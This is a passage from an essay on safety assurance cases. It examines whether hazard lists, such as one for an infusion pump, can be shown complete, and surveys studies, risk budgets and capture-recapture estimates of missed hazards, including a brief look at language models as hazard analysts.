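Controls can create dangers of their own, which are easy to overlook. The pump's backup battery protects against underdose but could overheat and start a fire, which is a new hazard. The air detector could give a false alarm and interrupt a drug the patient needs. An author might miss this because it is only a new cause of underdose, which already has a branch. The analysts therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis with the controls in the design until a round leads to no further changes.

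The premises also have to use each term in the same sense. An author might use ISO/IEC's broad definition of a hazard to argue that every loss passes through one, then use a list of five system states to argue that the list is complete. Each premise could be true in its own sense, but the conclusion wouldn't follow. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, asks reviewers to check that each claim means the same thing where the author establishes it and where the author relies on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, report that many assurance arguments use natural language inconsistently, and they have been exploring whether language models could rewrite claims more uniformly.

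A manufacturer can also be right by luck that its hazard list is complete. Rushby retells Bertrand Russell's example of someone who reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The time is correct, but she never considered that the clock might be broken. A manufacturer is in the same position if there is no sixth hazard but it never looked for one.

### What the argument has to cover

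In principle, an author has to consider every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. Rushby points out that these spaces are potentially infinite and that nobody has infinite resources to explore them. Dividing the job into parts makes it more manageable, and the list of hazards is only one of those parts.

| What to cover | A possible omission for the pump | What a tool can check | What people have to judge |
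|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and people affected | A patient on another machine | Every hazard is linked to a loss | Whose losses count |
| System boundary | The hospital's wireless network | Every connection in the design model has an entry | Whether real hospitals connect anything else |
| Life-cycle phases | Cleaning between patients | Every phase on a standard list has an entry | Whether staff do anything that the standard list omits |
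| Operating conditions | Use in a moving ambulance | Every listed condition has a test | Which conditions will occur |
| Hazards | The wrong drug | Every listed hazard has a branch | Whether the list matches the world |
| Causes | A service mode that switches off the dose limits | Every listed cause has a control | What else could cause the hazard |
| Controls | A dose limit that nobody has set for a new drug | Every control has a requirement and a test | Whether the control works and what new trouble it causes |
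| Evidence | Tests of an older software version | Version numbers match | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Period | A drug that comes into use after approval | The review date has not passed | Which changes would make the argument out of date |

Tools can compare records with each other, but people have to check the records against the world. Rushby divides assurance in much the same way. He wants justified belief that the requirements satisfy the customer's intent, that the assumptions correctly describe the world, that the specification satisfies the requirements given those assumptions, and that the implementation satisfies the specification. For software, the last two claims concern relations between documents, so tools can do part of the checking. The first two depend on the customer's intent and the state of the world, which are not documents, and the evidence for them is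 mostly about how carefully somebody questioned the customer and examined the world.

Tools are good at checking the structure of an argument. Clarissa/asce, which Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop, checks that an argument has a single top claim, that all its parts connect, and that every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or an accepted doubt. It does not interpret the claims, and it treats every step as accepted unless a person attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to a box for reviewers to tick, because a defeater is a specific objection that somebody can investigate. The drawback is that when a reviewer attaches no defeater, the record doesn't show whether they studied the hazard list and agreed with it or never looked at it.

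A tool can also do checks that would be impractical by hand. A pump with ten optional features can have up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, and a safety case for the basic model may not hold for all of them. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, describe a way to write one argument for a family of products, with each part labelled with the versions it applies to. When the design changes, their tool identifies which parts of the argument may be out of date, and for which versions. They tried it on a family of medical devices. This helps with completeness, but only for the versions and features that the engineers included in the model.

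Stating the period a safety claim covers can make the argument easier, though the period is easy to leave out. American aviation guidance describes catastrophic failures as so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. That life might be 100 million to a billion flights, while test flights before certification might number about 1,000. Rushby argues that regulators initially need confidence in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than the whole life, and that six months without a failure then supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. This works because airlines report incidents promptly and the regulator can ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 over battery problems in January 2013.

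The pump's manufacturer could similarly claim that the pump is safe for six months in ten named hospitals. Fewer new drugs will appear in six months than in ten years, and fewer patients will be exposed to a hazard that the analysts missed. But hospitals would have to report harm as reliably as airlines do.

### Side-claims

Authors have at least three ways to make the completeness premise explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby attach it as a side-claim to the step that divides the argument by hazard. The author has to claim that the analysts have identified all the hazards, and that the division considers them "both individually and in combination". In logical form:

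side-claim IMPLIES (narrower claims IMPLY broader claim)

This is equivalent to:

(side-claim AND narrower claims) IMPLIES broader claim

So the side-claim works like p₆ in the pump's argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate only so that it gets enough attention. The words "in combination" are a useful addition because the author must then consider cases like the fluid that disables both the pump's motor and its alarm.

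An author can support a side-claim with its own argument, which can be in a separate document. The author can also declare the side-claim an assumption and offer no support, but then it is no stronger than the assumption in the GSN example. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They would judge the analysis by the method's record, the reasons for trusting the method and the team's diligence, not by the number of hazards found. That seems right, because a team can lengthen a list with trivial entries.

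But a diligent hazard analysis can still be incomplete, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves draw a distinction that helps show the gap, between a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful". "A competent team completed a HAZOP of the pump" is a claim about something measured. An author needs a theory of how well HAZOPs work to get from that to the useful claim that the list contains every hazard that matters.

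They also discuss ways to express the weight of evidence. One of these, due to I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

weight = log [P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C)]

Suppose a reviewer thinks a team with a complete hazard list would produce a convincing HAZOP report 95% of the time, while a team that had missed a hazard might do so 80% of the time, because it doesn't know what it missed. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so a convincing report should raise the reviewer's confidence that the list is complete from 50% to only about 54%. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 for any document that would look much the same with or without a gap in the list.

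The side-claim also has two parts, and evidence for one may not support the other. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, knowing that a playing card is an ace is some evidence that it is the ace of hearts, but no evidence that it is red. A HAZOP team mostly considers deviations one at a time, so even an excellent HAZOP supports "we found the hazards" better than "we considered them in combination".

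### Confidence arguments

Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 to keep such matters out of the main argument. The person writing the safety case draws the usual branches for the hazards and puts a small black rectangle wherever the reader has to take something on trust. The writer then attaches a confidence argument to each rectangle, which Hawkins and colleagues call an assurance claim point. These points occur where claims support another claim and where the writer introduces context, makes an assumption or cites evidence.

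At the top of a hazard-directed argument, the author has to justify at least two links. The link from the safety claim to the strategy needs an explanation of why controlling the hazards would make the system safe, and the link to the hazard list needs an explanation of why the list is right. Hawkins and colleagues want a list to be both trustworthy and appropriate. A pump's list could be the correct version, written by competent people, and still be inappropriate for a hospital that uses the pump in ambulances.

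In each confidence argument, the author gives positive reasons to believe the assertion, claims to have identified the remaining gaps in knowledge (which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits), and argues that these gaps are acceptable. To accept a gap, the author has to show that contrary evidence probably doesn't exist, or that the rest of the safety argument depends little on the point. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a word processor might have corrupted the document that describes an insulin pump's design. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and because tests of the actual pump would reveal a serious error in the document.

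Arguing like this about a hazard list is much harder, because the safety argument depends heavily on the list and nothing in the other branches would make up for an omission. The author therefore has to show that contrary evidence, in this case a missing hazard, probably doesn't exist, which is the completeness premise again. The claim to have identified all the gaps in knowledge is another completeness premise, about the argument rather than the system.

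Hawkins and colleagues accept that authors may not be able to write a confidence argument for every point in a large safety case, so they suggest starting with the points that matter most to the main arguments about reducing risk. A sensible author would put the hazard list near the top, though a missing hazard has no branch in the argument to draw attention to it. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same weakness. For instance, the same people might have written and reviewed the pump's hazard list.

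Rushby thinks separating the two arguments is a mistake. He would put the reasons for believing a step in the text attached to that step, and any missing premise in the main argument. Hawkins and colleagues have a good reason for separating them. Authors who mix everything together tend to produce long, rambling arguments with material added just in case. Rushby quotes that observation with approval, but concludes that authors should write stricter steps.

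For the hazard list, Rushby's layout is better. If the evidence for completeness fails, the main argument visibly loses a premise. In the other layout, all the branches stay in place, and the reader finds the problem only by following the black rectangle to the confidence argument. An author could get most of the benefits of both layouts by stating in the main argument that the list contains every hazard that matters, and leaving the details about the team and its method to a confidence argument.

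### Machine-checked proofs

Some researchers want a computer to check that the narrower claims entail the broader one. Viger, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures*, proposed templates for dividing claims. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, expressed the templates in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They consider only claims that every member of some set has a given property.

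The author can divide either the property or the set. Dividing the property means replacing it with others that together imply it. For example, if a nurse must confirm the rate before the pump loads it, and the pump must load the rate before the motor starts, then the nurse must confirm the rate before the motor starts. Lean can prove this from the meaning of "before". Dividing the set means making the same claim about several smaller sets, X₁ to Xₙ, such as the pump's delivery modes. Lean then also requires proof that every member of X belongs to at least one of the smaller sets, a condition Murphy and colleagues name "complete".

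X ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

That condition is the completeness premise in mathematical form. An author can prove it for the delivery modes because the software's code defines them, but no code defines the ways a pump could hurt a patient. If the author defines X as the five listed hazards, the proof is immediate, but the theorem doesn't cover the wrong bag of drug. If X means every hazard in the world, the author has no formal definition of X to use in a Lean proof.

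Even inside a model, people have to check that the model and the formulas mean what they should. In their later work on product families, Murphy and colleagues give an example where a tool checks that whenever an alarm state occurs, a safe state eventually follows. The tool's result supports only the claim that the model contains no violation. The example relies on expert opinion for the claims that the formula captures the intended property and that a successful check justifies the conclusion. The experts would have to consider, for instance, that the formula contains no deadline, so a pump could run for an hour after the alarm before stopping and still satisfy it.

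*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) similarly divides the claim that a system meets a requirement into three parts: the model is valid, the formula expresses the requirement, and the model satisfies the formula. Engineers usually rely on manual review to show the first two, and a proof shows the third. Because of this dependence on informal checking, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* that engineers can rarely formalise an assurance case completely. Murphy and colleagues say that full formalisation would not even be desirable, since people with different backgrounds have to read the case.

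### Should the steps be deductive?

Proof checkers work only on deductive steps, but an author can write a deductive step in ordinary English, and Rushby thinks authors should. He starts from an inductive step:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ SUGGESTS c

If the step is any good, adding some further premise, a, would make it deductive:

a AND p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

Rushby considers the step a fallacy if nobody can imagine a premise that would repair it. If the author knows the missing premise, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. An author who leaves the step inductive must therefore not know the missing premise, and can't say how much doubt it represents.

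His other, practical argument is that a real assurance case is too big for anybody to grasp as a whole, so reviewers need to check it one step at a time. For a deductive step, they check whether the premises imply the conclusion. For an inductive step, they also have to decide whether the gap between premises and conclusion matters, and the answer may depend on something elsewhere in the case. Rushby allows inductive steps in drafts, because authors discover missing premises as they work.

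Arguments over hazards are the obvious counterexample, since nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete. Rushby answers that the author can add a premise that the listed hazards are the only ones, as he did for the GSN standard's example. He insists that this is not a trick, because reviewers can direct their doubts at the evidence for that premise, including how well the hazard analysis method has worked before.

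Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the proposal for confidence arguments, doubts that this achieves much. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, he describes the logic of most safety arguments: the analysts identified hazards adequately and the designers manage all the identified hazards acceptably, so they manage all hazards acceptably. An author can make this deductive by changing "identified hazards adequately" to "identified all hazards". But Graydon says that this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", moving the doubt from the inference to the premise.

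Rushby largely agrees. He concedes that, strictly, every assurance case is inductive because nobody is omniscient, and says he aims to collect all the doubt in the evidence. The remaining disagreement is about where readers will notice doubt most easily. Rushby's position is stronger here, because a reviewer can accept "the analysts identified hazards adequately" without much thought, but is likely to respond to "there are no other hazards" by trying to think of one.

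His claim that an author can know nothing about the missing premise is too strong. An author may know from other projects how often similar lists leave something out, without knowing what this list leaves out. The premise "these are the only hazards" is also almost certainly false for any real machine. For example, a patient could trip over the pump's power cable. The premise has to be that the other hazards don't matter, and someone then has to say how much risk would matter.

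Graydon has wider doubts about formal arguments. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed some kind of formal safety or security argument. Few made explicit claims about benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Fewer people can also read a formal argument. A safety argument has to inform managers who are thinking of changing how they operate the system, engineers who modify it and staff who monitor it, and many of them don't read formal logic. One group of researchers first hoped to generate a comprehensive safety case from proofs about software, but admitted that direct conversion produced far too much detail. In later work they generated only the part of the argument about whether the code met its specification.

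These objections apply much less to Rushby's proposal than to the Lean proofs. Graydon distinguishes three meanings of "formal": fixed rules for writing an argument, symbols instead of words, and deductive instead of inductive steps. A manager can read "these are the only hazards" as easily as any other English sentence. The Lean work came after Graydon's survey, but its examples and case study show only that the method can be used, and not that it catches mistakes human reviewers would miss.

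An author also cannot simply calculate how strong an inductive argument is. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals for doing so. They tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, then looked for a case, often a small variation on that example, where the proposal gave an implausible answer. They found such a case for nine of the twelve. Only two of the proposals came with any empirical assessment.

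Bloomfield and Rushby's method of multiplying confidences is open to the same suspicion. They think the other methods fail because those methods use probability to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. Their own method applies numbers only to arguments that people have already judged sound. They intended to try it on Graydon and Holloway's examples once their tools were ready, which would be a fair test.

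### Splits that leave nothing out

Some splits are exhaustive by construction. For example, every harm to a patient either involves a listed hazard or doesn't, and a proof assistant like Lean could prove this without any facts about pumps. But the second category includes every danger that nobody has thought of, and the author still has to show that the risk in that category is low.

A better-chosen split can help analysts find a missing hazard. For example, the patient receives either the prescribed drug or something else, and if it is the prescribed drug, the rate is too high, too low or right. Writing this down makes a team consider what "something else" might be, and they will probably think of the wrong bag. The original five hazards did not prompt that question because they were all based on the assumption that the bag held the right drug.

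In the remaining case, the patient receives the right drug at the right rate and is harmed anyway. Possible causes include air in the line, infection, electric shock, an allergic reaction to the tubing, a burning battery and a prescription that was wrong from the start. Any kinds of harm the analysts have missed now fall in this case rather than in the cases about drug and rate. The analysts can split it further, for example into harm from the fluid path and harm from everything else, but a catch-all category will always remain.

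The guarantee also depends on clear definitions. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, split infusions into commanded and uncommanded. If a different engineer analyzes each category, both may omit a Bluetooth attack because each expects the other to cover it.

An author can sometimes deal with a leftover case without listing what is in it. Suppose that for certain drugs the hospital uses only syringes that hold less than a harmful dose. Then a single syringe can't deliver a harmful overdose, whether the cause is the motor, the software, the nurse's typing or something nobody has imagined. Instead of a complete list of causes, the author needs a few premises: the syringe contains the right drug at the right strength, the patient is not unusually sensitive to it, and nobody fits a second syringe too soon. Any of these could be false, but each is specific enough to check.

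### A risk budget for the pump

No general limit of this kind covers every way that a pump might hurt somebody, so the manufacturer needs to know how much risk it can leave in "everything else". Suppose a strict regulator accepts at most 1 serious harm per million infusions. The manufacturer has good evidence that each of its five listed hazards causes serious harm in at most 1 infusion in 10 million. Let u be the chance that an infusion causes serious harm with no listed hazard involved. The pump meets the target if:

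5 × (1 in 10 million) + u ≤ 1 in a million

So u can be at most 5 in 10 million. Adding the risks is valid even if the hazards are not independent, because the sum can only overstate the total, by counting a harm twice when two hazards contribute to it. However, each of the five limits has to be right. If the manufacturer calculated one of them by assuming that the motor and the alarm fail independently, fluid in the casing could make it wrong. The limits also have to hold all at once. If the manufacturer is 99% confident in each, it can claim only about 95% confidence in all five, since the chances of error could add up to 5 × 1%.

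The budget replaces "every hazard is on the list" with a claim that could be true. The pump can have any number of unlisted hazards, including the power cable, as long as together they cause no more than 5 serious harms in 10 million infusions. The author can draw this claim as a sixth branch, but somebody has to justify the number.

The risk from one omitted hazard can easily exceed that number. Suppose nurses hang the wrong drug in 1 infusion in 100,000, and a tenth of these mistakes cause serious harm. These mistakes then cause 1 serious harm per million infusions, twice the allowance for all unlisted hazards. The total risk is at least 1 in a million, and could reach 1.5 in a million if the listed hazards are at their limits.

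More work on the listed hazards would barely help. If the manufacturer cut the risk from each one tenfold, together they would use up 0.5 in 10 million. The allowance for everything else would rise from 5 to 9.5 in 10 million, but the risk from the wrong bag alone would still exceed that allowance.

The sixth branch is difficult to support. To show from use alone, with 95% confidence, that u is below 5 in 10 million, the manufacturer would need about 6 million infusions with no serious harm from an unlisted hazard. It can't get that evidence before it sells the pump, but it can limit the damage from being wrong by claiming safety only for a short period in a few hospitals.

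Suppose ten hospitals carry out 20,000 infusions in the first six months. If u is within its allowance, the expected number of serious harms from unlisted hazards is at most 20,000 × 5 in 10 million, or 0.01. If the manufacturer has misjudged the pump and u is a hundred times the allowance, the expected number is 1. The hospitals would have to recognise and report any such harm, even if the pump appeared to be working perfectly.

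## How much hazard identification misses, and how to estimate it

If the pump's manufacturer sets aside part of its risk budget for unlisted hazards, it needs to estimate how much a hazard list usually leaves out. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving several teams the same system to analyse, or by comparing a team's list with actual accidents. Most studies are small, but they suggest a single analysis by competent people misses many hazards.

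*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) defines completeness either as the proportion of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds, or as the proportion of the actual risk, measured as expected loss. Suppose the pump has ten hazards and the analysts find nine, but the tenth, the wrong bag, causes half of all injuries. Their list is 90% complete by the first measure and 50% by the second. The risk budget depends on the second measure, but researchers mostly report something like the first, because list entries are easier to count than losses.

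Both measures require a full list to compare with, and nobody has one. Taylor and colleagues suggest three substitutes: a method that is complete within narrow limits, case histories from similar plants, and the plant's own record once it is running. For a Danish methanol distillation unit, they did a HAZOP and a separate analysis of operator errors. Their initial analysis still overlooked the need for some safety equipment, which was added after ad hoc checks during commissioning.

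### Teams that analysed the same system

Between 1998 and 2001, the European ASSURANCE project had seven teams, from organisations such as Det Norske Veritas, the Dutch research institute TNO and Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analyse the same plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams worked from the same documents, visited the site once and could question the staff, but each searched for hazards in its own way. Some started from a major release and worked down to its causes. Others used HAZOP or similar methods to work up from deviations and component failures, or divided the plant into areas and went through each with a checklist.

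*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important events. This is reassuring about large and fairly obvious dangers, such as those from a tank holding up to 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia. But importance was judged only by the teams themselves, so the comparison could not have revealed an event that all seven missed.

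The agreement concerned the scenarios that matter most for calculating the risk to people living nearby. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that extending it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the techniques differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and ways to prevent them. A safety case has to cover both risk calculation and prevention, so this warning matters at least as much as the main result.

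The teams also disagreed about the frequency of accidents they had all identified. Their estimates for a rupture or disconnection between a road tanker and its unloading arm ranged from about once in 500 years to about once in 7 million years, a factor of 14,000. The estimates differed partly because the teams had considered different causes of failure. A team can therefore identify a hazard and still badly misjudge its risk because it missed some of the causes. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

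A study in a London health service found much less agreement. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops on clinics for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the work step by step and asks what would happen if something went wrong. The other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

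The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group found 72 in six hours. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the HFMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The lists also differed on serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None of these 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that somebody records the wrong dose.

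Potts and colleagues had no definitive list of risks either, but could compare both workshops with earlier investigations of incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. These sources had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both workshops. The task diagram covered only work under the service's own control, so neither group had much reason to look beyond it. The HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the handling of needles, although the clinics took blood samples.

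Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Safety case writers rely on the same kind of evidence when they support a completeness claim with the opinion of the people who listed the hazards.

The study had only two groups of five, none of the participants had used either method before, and nine of the ten wanted more time. Some of the difference between the lists may be due to the different people in each group. But a manufacturer that relies on one HAZOP by one team has the same problem, since it can't know what another team would have found.

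### Lists compared with accidents

Accidents are a better test of hazard identification than agreement between analyses, because they happen whether or not anybody predicted them. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas tested HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks against parallel analyses by other people, the results of other methods, and actual accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome quote the HAZOP results in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006). HAZOP found 89% of what it could have been expected to find, judging by all the methods together, but only 71% of what appeared in accident reports. We would expect roughly this gap if different methods miss some of the same things.

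Caseley and colleagues also mention a case in Suokas's work where the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. One case is weak evidence, but confidence arguments often rest on the team's experience, so it would be useful to know how well experience predicts the quality of a hazard list.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. They treated the contributors to each incident as the ground truth and judged which contributors would have been identified by four methods: HAZOP, FMEA, an analysis of operators' errors, and a method for finding weaknesses in management. The overall score was 0.55, meaning the methods would have identified slightly more than half of the contributors.

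| Type of contributor | Share that the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| People | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |

After reading what went wrong at these plants, Suokas and Pyy judged what the four methods would have found. Nobody ran the methods on the plants, and hindsight could easily have made the contributors look easier to find. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact figures. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistaken beliefs about the state of the process were the hardest to identify. For the pump, this suggests that an analysis is more likely to give proper attention to the bubble detector than to a nurse who misunderstands the display.

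A later hospital study did use lists that real teams had produced. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams apply FMEA to the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, then searched the hospitals' incident reports from the previous three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route.

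The teams' lists omitted only two of the types of failure in the reports, but those two accounted for 41% of the incidents. This is a real example of the difference between Taylor's two measures. A consultant who reviewed the results named other important omissions that the reports hadn't revealed, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. The numbers are small, and a hospital's incident reports are an incomplete record of what goes wrong. But the incidents happened before the teams met, and missed doses were the most commonly reported failure, so a team that had read the reports first would have had little excuse for omitting missed doses. Using sources beyond their own experience, as Shebl and colleagues recommend, seems like the minimum a team should do.

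A second analysis can find causes of accidents that the first missed. If two analyses each miss 29% of the causes, as HAZOP did in Suokas's figures, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same cause only 0.29 × 0.29, or about 8%, of the time. That figure is optimistic because the misses may not be independent. In the warfarin clinics, both groups missed much the same things because they started from the same diagram. The pump's manufacturer would probably gain more from a second team with a different diagram, or from hospital incident reports, than from a second HAZOP of the same drawings.

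### Does STPA find more?

Supporters of STPA have an explanation for the poor results on people and management. The method's control diagram includes nurses, managers and regulators as well as equipment, so an analyst has to consider how each could give an unsafe command. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) makes the related point that few causes of the Texas City refinery explosion were random device failures and that flawed management contributed heavily. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) go further and argue that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness and that only a system approach can provide it.

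These are reasons to expect STPA to do better, but they are not measurements. A fair test would give matched teams the same system and the same number of hours, with one using STPA and the others using FMEA or fault trees, and score their lists against hazards that no team knew about beforehand.

The nearest thing to such a test is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2021), which compares STPA with two other systems-based methods, not with FMEA or fault trees. It measures how consistent analysts are when they repeat an analysis and how well their results agree with a reference standard. STPA produced the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, so the number of risks a method produces is poor evidence of how good its list is.

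Hazard analyses done in practice often don't show what a second method would have added, because the analysts use only one. Radiation therapy uses FMEA, fault trees and STPA, but in 49 of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, the analysts used a single method.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google that provides some evidence in STPA's favour. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Incidents are a better standard than another team's opinion. But the claim that they would have been prevented is also a judgement made afterwards, and no second team tried another method on the same service.

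Mylius's own study applies STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. The analysis made explicit technical, human and organisational causes that the sketch had not. This supports using STPA to check the causes in an existing argument. It is weaker evidence for using STPA to identify hazards, because Mylius took the list of 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumed somebody had already prepared, and worked through only one of them in detail. The study also had no independent list of causes to compare with, so we don't know how many causes STPA missed, or how many a careful HAZOP team would have found in the same time.

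### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, and many researchers now use language models for part of it. A model can process every command in a diagram without fatigue, but it can also cite a safety standard that doesn't exist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this and other faults.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool asks a model to write the losses, the hazards and the control diagram. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for each combination of a command in the diagram and one of STPA's four types of unsafe control. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. They call this "completeness by construction", but it covers only what is in the diagram. If the model leaves the pharmacist who prepares the bags out of the pump's diagram, the software creates no entries for the pharmacist's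 decisions. The tool leaves the harder part of the analysis, deciding what belongs in the diagram, to the model.

Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The study did not score these against accidents or an expert's list, so the totals don't show how many real dangers the models found. It mainly measured coverage against 29 principles that Tetteh and colleagues had derived for tools of this kind. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of stronger models recovered 26 of the 29, and a weaker pair recovered 15. This suggests that the choice of model matters a lot, but recovering a principle such as "keep a log of every call to the model" is different from finding a hazard of an infusion pump.

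Tetteh and colleagues also report that coverage jumped to 100% in an early experiment, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the work with the models' randomness under control. A long list of hazards from a single model run could likewise be due to chance.

A more informative test would use systems with a known accident record and count how many of the causes a model identifies before seeing that record. The accidents would have to be recent or unpublished, since a model's training data may include the famous ones, and it would then be recalling their causes rather than finding them by analysis. Human teams also have this advantage, but to a lesser degree. I would not take any of this as evidence that models are worse than people at finding hazards, since none of these studies compared the two directly.

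### Estimating the number of missed hazards

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and counting the tagged fish in a second catch. Caseley and colleagues apply this method, called capture-recapture, to hazard lists. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards in the pump, a second team finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 hazards, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 15 must be half of 30. In general:

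estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) ÷ hazards on both lists

The two teams together found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so about 5 are still missing.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on a British defence project where two contractors competed to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard logs halfway through the competition and at the end. Potts and colleagues made a similar estimate for the warfarin clinics, counting each partial match as half a match. The table also includes the same calculation for the two antibiotic teams, which each listed 50 failures and had 17 in common.

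| Lists compared | List 1 | List 2 | On both | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence equipment, halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 | 12 |
| Defence equipment, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 | 1 |
| Warfarin clinics | 61 | 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 | about 80 |
| Hospital antibiotics | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 64 |

The defence figures are hard to interpret, although they look reassuring by the end. The estimated total fell from 68 to 47, but a third of the hazards are unlikely to have gone away. The designs had developed in the meantime, and a different auditor made the second comparison. An auditor who is more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard will find a larger overlap and so estimate a smaller total. For instance, one contractor listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate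 training and inadequate manuals, and an auditor has to decide whether to count that as one match, three or none.

Matching was also difficult in the warfarin study, where the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately about which risks matched. Similarly, the first version of Tetteh and colleagues' software tool reported total disagreement between models that differed only in their names for the same component.

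Even with perfect matching, the estimate depends on two assumptions that are rarely true of hazards. The teams have to work independently, and each hazard has to be about as easy to find as any other. Suppose the pump has 20 easy hazards, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team lists 18 easy hazards and 2 hard ones. They have about 16.4 in common, so the formula gives:

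20 × 20 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 24.4

The teams found 23.6 different hazards between them and missed 16.4, nearly all of them hard to find, but from the estimate they would conclude that they had missed fewer than one. A hazard outside the diagram both teams used has no effect on the estimate, because neither team could ever find it.

The formula can also give too high a total, for example when one team looks mainly at the electronics and the other mainly at the nurses, so that their lists overlap very little. This may partly explain the large estimates in the two hospital studies. But teams that share a standard, a checklist and professional training are more likely to find the same things, which makes the estimate too low. This problem could be worse for language models, which have learned from much of the same text.

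A small estimated gap is therefore a poor reason to stop searching, although a large one is a good reason to continue. The same caution applies to repeating an analysis with the same method. Refineries that redo the HAZOP of a unit tend to discover less risk each time, which may be because little is left to find or because the method keeps missing the same things.

Capture-recapture also counts hazards without accounting for how much risk each one adds. If the pump has five missing hazards, they could include the power cable, which adds little risk, or the wrong bag, which alone would add twice the risk allowed for all unlisted hazards.

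### Estimating the chance of a new kind of event

The Good-Turing estimate comes closer to measuring risk. It is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose measure of the weight of evidence appeared earlier. It uses events that have already happened, such as incident reports, and asks how likely the next one is to be of a type nobody has seen:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total number of events

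Suppose hospitals have reported 200 incidents with the pump, and the manufacturer has sorted them into 15 types. Eleven types have occurred several times and four only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 4 ÷ 200, or 2%.

The type of any one of the 200 reports would be new to someone who had seen the other 199 only if that type occurred once, which is true of 4 reports. The next report should have about the same chance of being a new type, roughly 4 in 200.

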